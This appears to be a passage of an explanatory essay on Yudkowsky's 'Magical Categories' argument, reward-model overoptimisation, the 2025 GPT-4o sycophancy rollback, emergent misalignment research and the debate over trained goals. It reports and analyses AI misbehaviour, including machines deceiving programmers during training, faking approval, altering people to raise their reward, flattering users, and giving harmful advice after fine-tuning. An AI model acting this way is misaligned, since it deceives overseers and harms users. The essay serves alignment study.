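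Yudkowsky replied that he had not, at any point since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's model of the world and getting it into the AI's preferences. He argued that the second is harder and more dangerous because the preferences have to match human wishes, which are complicated. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

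One commenter then tried to state the disagreement fairly. If human values are complicated, an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance. But if GPT-4 can report them, the short instruction "ask GPT-4 what is good" might be enough. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment.

The phone call is not a very good comparison, because a stranger would lack the context, could not read through a long plan and would be too slow to consult about every decision. A language model inside the system could have the relevant information and answer about every decision. The objection still matters, though, because a judgement is useful only if the rest of the system acts on it. The judgement must also stay reliable when a powerful system searches for plans that score well, which is a much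 harder test than answering questions.

Yudkowsky also did not want a superintelligence to run the galaxy on a language model's predictions of what people say about morality. He preferred to give it goals such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, which he thought were missing from the training data because humans do not have such values. Another commenter replied that people write about these ideas even if they don't live by them, so a model could learn them too.

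The 2008 post partly supports each side. Yudkowsky is right that he never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he did argue that nobody could convey "good" to a machine through the training data available in its "childhood", before it became powerful. GPT-4 learned a good approximation of ordinary moral judgement while it was still much worse than people at many other things. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that they had not predicted that AI would become so capable with language so early. Developers therefore have a chance to use these moral concepts before a system is too powerful to correct, which the post did not lead readers to expect.

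### Stated values and values after reflection

Much of the argument over GPT-4 came from two meanings of "human values". One is what people report when asked what they value or what they would do. GPT-4 can supply these values, as can almost anyone who conducts a survey. The other is what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls this "coherent extrapolated volition", and he had something like it in mind when he wrote in 2008 that people would have to argue about new borderline cases before they could label them.

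Working out the results of such reflection would require new moral ideas. The commenter who drew the distinction thought this was about as hard as making original discoveries in science, and far beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that the ideal was coherent. If it isn't, people's values don't determine an answer, so more capable machines won't find one.

Barnett replied that the first powerful AIs may not need this ideal. Yudkowsky had advised people to begin with an AI that does limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI needs to know which side effects people would hate, but does not need a complete theory of what is good. Yudkowsky had still described that smaller problem as difficult, and GPT-4 was real progress on it. Ordinary moral judgement is a much less adequate guide for an AI that would decide humanity's whole future, since people using that judgement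 have endorsed slavery and religious executions.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects different minds to form many of the same concepts, wrote about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that it would not surprise him to find something like the human concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected AI and human concepts of actions to match less closely, and concepts that depend on the mind using them to match least.

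Yudkowsky gave "easy to understand" as an example of a category that depends partly on who is doing the thinking. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky thought that human values depend heavily on the thinker in this way, and so does corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. This view was milder than the one he had published in 2022, when he called the thoughts of AI systems "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

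Chess offers a way to test part of this prediction, because strong players share many concepts. In 2025 researchers looked for six of these concepts inside a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They built a set of 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorised patterns help less. The network's early layers matched the human concepts well, but its deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, matched them less well.

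This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that human and machine concepts diverge as they get closer to action. The evidence is only suggestive, because the methods may miss a concept that a layer stores in an unfamiliar form. The network had also learned to play chess rather than to predict what people say about it, so its training favoured keeping human concepts much less than a language model's training does.

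Another reader objected that concepts also differ between people. If a couple divorces and gets a Catholic annulment, a priest might say they were never married, while their friends would say they were. The meaning of "married" depends on who is speaking, but an outsider can learn how both the priest and the friends use the word. A different kind of mind can likewise learn a concept that depends on the thinker, if it has enough evidence about the people who use it.

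Wentworth made a similar point when he returned to the discussion about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does, but thought it might well form the concept to predict people. Its makers could then use the concept, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about it. He also mostly wanted powerful AI for science and engineering, which he thought would need few such concepts.

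Wentworth also doubted that corrigibility depends on the thinker as much as Yudkowsky had said. Yudkowsky explained it by asking an AI to imagine building another AI, while knowing that it might make mistakes, and to consider how it would want the new AI to behave. This explanation makes the AI think about itself, but the behaviour it would want might have a simpler description. Wentworth suggested one based on instrumental goals, which are pursued only as a means to something else. If I fetch you a screwdriver because you are mending a chair, I have a reason not to break the chair on the way, and to stop if you no longer need the screwdriver. An AI that treated all its goals like this might accept correction without a complete account of human values.

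Yudkowsky also doubted that current training methods could reliably make an AI pursue the right concept, even if the AI had learned it. He guessed that this was the larger source of disagreement. Wentworth shared this doubt. He hoped instead to find the part of a network that searches for plans and aim it directly at a chosen concept, much as Legg had proposed in 2008.

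## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy a learned category

### A perfect smile classifier

Yudkowsky ended *Magical Categories* by arguing that Hibbard's machine would be dangerous even if its learned concept covered every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. The machine would seem to work during its "childhood", because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was superintelligent and had its own nanotechnology, it would tear off people's faces, fix them in lasting grins and mass-produce copies.

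Better labels would not prevent this, since the classifier already identifies smiles correctly. Smiles usually accompany happiness because of how people work, but a powerful enough machine could produce smiles without happiness. The example is a little unfair to Hibbard, because he wanted to reward happiness, and a perfect recogniser of happiness would not classify a face wired into a grin as happy.

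A commenter below the post questioned the childhood stage. A few programmers can supply only a few smiles, far fewer than the machine could get later by copying faces. A machine whose goal was as many smiles as possible would therefore behave well mainly to trick its programmers, if it could foresee this. It might even tell them that it understood the morality behind their lessons. This version requires a machine with more foresight, but it makes good behaviour in childhood much weaker evidence of good goals.

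Yudkowsky also repeated his 2006 objection to Hibbard's revised design, that a machine could fake the human agreement meant to train its recogniser. In the new version, the machine mass-produces things it classifies as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The fake agreement would teach the recogniser to count hydrogen as happiness, and the machine could then get its reward from hydrogen. This assumes that the machine plans for what its recogniser will count as happiness in the future. A machine that judged its plans by what the recogniser counts as happiness now would gain nothing from fake agreement.

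### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard had heard a related objection in June 2006 from Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 mailing list. Powell said that a machine built to make people happy would find their pleasure centres and leave those switched on. Hibbard replied, much as he had to Yudkowsky in 2003, that most people would not recognise this as "long-term life satisfaction", and asked why a machine that shared their judgement would do something they plainly didn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would pursue only what made them happy.

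Six years later, Hibbard admitted an error in the designs he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008. The AI would increase its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He called this one example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, a problem Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already described. He replaced his earlier designs with a new one and added that the "smiley face" argument was now moot.

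Hibbard was right that these are different errors. In the error he admitted, the machine recognises satisfaction correctly and the people really are satisfied. But this closely resembles the face-copying argument, because in both cases the machine fulfils a correctly learned category in a way that nobody wanted. Hibbard had in effect accepted Yudkowsky's second argument while still rejecting the first. Continual relearning would not help, since the machine would be relearning from people it had already altered.

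### Measuring over-optimisation

Nobody can test the face-copying scenario, but researchers can measure what happens as a system gets better at satisfying a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements, and its scores are used to train another system. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made an early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true quality of an answer. This model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of its choices. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

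They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed one of two formulas:

- In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Here R = d(α − βd).
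- In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. Here R = d(α − β log d).

α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast true quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain reaches 2.5 at d = 5 and disappears at d = 10. In reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score generally keeps rising after the gold score has begun to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

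Gao and colleagues thought true quality fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike any the proxy had trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, a proxy might keep rewarding length long after extra length had stopped helping. The molecular smiley face is an extreme case of this problem. Random errors in the proxy would not normally explain the fall, because if they were independent of quality and fairly well behaved, true quality would still rise, though more slowly than the proxy score.

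The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's first argument better than his second. The proxies' boundaries were slightly wrong, and optimisation pushed outputs into the regions where they were wrong. Gao and colleagues noted that their setup left out any difference between the labels and what people really want, which is what matters when the classifier is perfect. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable models.

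An imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answers does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation finds.

Hibbard's idea of continual relearning is a stronger answer here than it was to the problem of altered humans. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers split the training into k rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh judgements before each round. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. They didn't test this experimentally, and it can't hold for unlimited k.

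More comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, so a developer who began with 1,000 would need about a trillion.

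Their theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other answer's, so it leaves out most of what makes learning from examples possible. The formula still fitted their experiments closely, though one might have expected real networks to beat it easily. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons.

### The flattering chatbot

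A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

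OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

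The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the users' response. It later said this was the wrong call.

GPT‑4o's training resembles Hibbard's plan fairly closely, since in both cases signs of human satisfaction reinforce a machine's behaviour. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Hibbard had proposed almost the same remedy in 2004. By 2012 he thought a powerful machine could satisfy even that measure by changing the people it was meant to satisfy.

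The GPT-4o case also differs from Yudkowsky's example in important ways. Users clicked the thumbs themselves, so this signal did not depend on a machine recognising happiness, and it was only one of several. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o wanted approval or planned how to get it. OpenAI could also restore the old version in about a day. The case still illustrates Yudkowsky's second argument better than the reward-model experiments do, because a thumbs-up could record exactly what a user liked and still reward the wrong answer.

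### From insecure code to bad advice

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change the model in ways the examples do not mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. They first released the result in February 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

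After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1, given the same fine-tuning, did so about 50% of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

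Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the answers. If so, it had learned something that the code alone did not contain.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without code, by training models on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that training was activating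 something already in the model. They found that strengthening an internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona", increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

These results can support Yudkowsky's critics. Nobody told the model that insecure code, Nazism and dangerous medical advice have anything in common, yet training on one of them made the others more likely. A natural explanation is that the model had already learned a broad category of good and bad behaviour, and the new examples moved it towards the bad side. If this also works in the other direction, a few good examples might improve behaviour far beyond the cases they cover.

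The same results also support Yudkowsky. The examples were only about code, and a model that wrote bad code but was otherwise unchanged would have fitted them just as well. The model generalised differently from how the researchers expected. In an experiment reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences written by a misaligned model could make a second model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person checking those sequences would have had little chance of noticing that they could have this effect.

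Later work suggests that "a single learned category of good" is too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could partly predict where bad behaviour would appear by comparing the original model's internal state on a new question with its state on the training examples. The more the two states differed, the less evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced the misalignment by about half on average.

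The researchers also compared the internal changes caused by different training sets, using a scale on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In one model, the changes from bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the direction found with insecure code from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. So the model seems to have learned several connections between kinds of bad behaviour, some of which depend on format in a way that human morality does not.

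### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

The face-copying machine has smiles as its goal. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argued that training does not usually produce goals of this kind. He was responding to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. This guess is much the same idea as the molecular smiley face.

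Pope thought that training a network on an objective "almost never" gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Language models predict text, but he saw no sign that this was their goal. When told that they could influence their future training data, they did not simply choose the most predictable texts. He compared this to water, which flows downhill but does not dig out lakebeds so that it can sink further. He also argued that people's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. Pope later admitted that he had overstated the dark room example, because people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

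His objection is strong against anyone who assumes that a trained network will pursue its reward. It is weaker against Hibbard's design, in which a machine predicts human happiness and treats the predictions as its values. It also gives little reason to dismiss over-optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, selecting the answers with the highest proxy scores eventually makes them worse, even though the language model doesn't change and need not have any goals.

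Pope's remedy was to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. He acknowledged that this is hard when developers use learned reward functions whose exact boundaries they don't know. This difficulty is similar to the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that there is no simple, predictable relationship between what developers ask for, what training rewards, which preferences the AI develops, and how it satisfies them once it has more power. They think the resulting preferences would be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to differ from human ones. They therefore agree with Pope that a system trained to produce smiles need not want smiles, but they expect it to want something else just as dangerous.

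Yudkowsky and Soares compared training to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream even though no ice cream existed when their tastes evolved. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied, "You do get what you train for." They objected that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. Training adjusts the whole network directly, so it is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

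Barnett and colleagues also rejected the book's evidence that AIs have "alien" drives, pointing out that people also do the things it cited, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and GPT-4o's sycophancy. Research on emergent misalignment gives this view some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the internal features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But human-like drives are not necessarily safe. A commenter on the essay observed that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

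"You do get what you train for" is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI partly trained GPT-4o for approval and got a model that sought approval more readily than the company wanted. The slogan fits the insecure-code models less well, since they sometimes praised Nazis, who did not appear in their training examples. Barnett and colleagues are right that training strongly shapes behaviour, but developers still have to know what a model will learn from their examples and rewards.

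Yudkowsky and Soares called emergent misalignment a minor positive update. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to the book, they said the result might make weak AIs easier to train to behave well. But they doubted that the model's concept of "goodness" matched real goodness closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue it. The concept might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They also doubted that having such a concept meant the AI was driven by it.

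The book presents the childhood problem as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried. Any solution must work the first time it is applied to an AI that powerful. Barnett and colleagues did not expect such a sharp division. They compared future AIs to Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but cannot take over the world, and thought developers would find and fix problems while AIs were at similar intermediate stages.

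OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is a good example of this process. The company's tests missed the model's flattery, but monitoring after release caught it within days because it was obvious once enough people were using the model. An AI that behaved well only until it could stop people from correcting it would give developers much less to notice.
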